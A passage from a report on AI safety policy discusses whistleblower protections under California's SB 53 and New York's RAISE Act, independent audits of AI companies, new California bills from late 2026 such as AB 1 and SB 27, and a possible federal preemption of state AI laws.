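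Journalists and independent evaluators are not on the list of people whom staff may tell. This part of the law would therefore have given little help to the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed if they had only shared material with an outside organisation. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. European law is broader. It covers contractors and can protect people who go public after officials fail to act or when danger to the public is imminent.

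Whistleblowers usually come forward only when they think something is wrong, whereas an independent assessor can also check ordinary work. METR's voluntary pilot showed that assessors can do this before a release, but participating companies were free to leave. A law could make such assessments compulsory. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, an earlier version of the bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, which gave the young auditing industry time to grow. The auditors would have checked whether a company followed its own safety procedures, which is easier than judging whether those procedures were good enough.

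Independent assessment, whistleblower protection and public versions of the summaries would work best together. An auditor can find an error in a summary, but voters won't know about it unless someone publishes the result. Without an auditor, a public summary is only the company's account. Whistleblower protection is also needed because an employee may know about a model that the company never showed the auditor.

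### New bills in Sacramento and Washington

In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws on independent auditors and then ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, two years after vetoing a tougher bill (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations would require independent testing through training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to build better AI (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

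Legislators introduced several bills on 7 December. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes a proposal to station independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. In *RTFB* (2026), Mowshowitz supports two of the bills, AB 1 and SB 27. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53. SB 27 would go well beyond disclosure by limiting the computing that companies use for AI research and making them wait before using a new model in that research. Mowshowitz would not have supported SB 27 a year earlier, but now considers it a risk worth taking because AI may soon be able to improve itself.

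New York and Illinois have followed California's first law with laws of their own. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three states' laws.

Congress could override much of this. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but the idea has returned in a draft of the Great American AI Act, which has supporters in both parties. The draft would set up a federal framework and, for three years, block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), so SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act is due to start on time. If Congress passed the draft as written, California might be unable to enforce some of the new testing requirements. The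 public could also lose what little it now learns from the state laws, unless the federal framework required companies to disclose at least as much.
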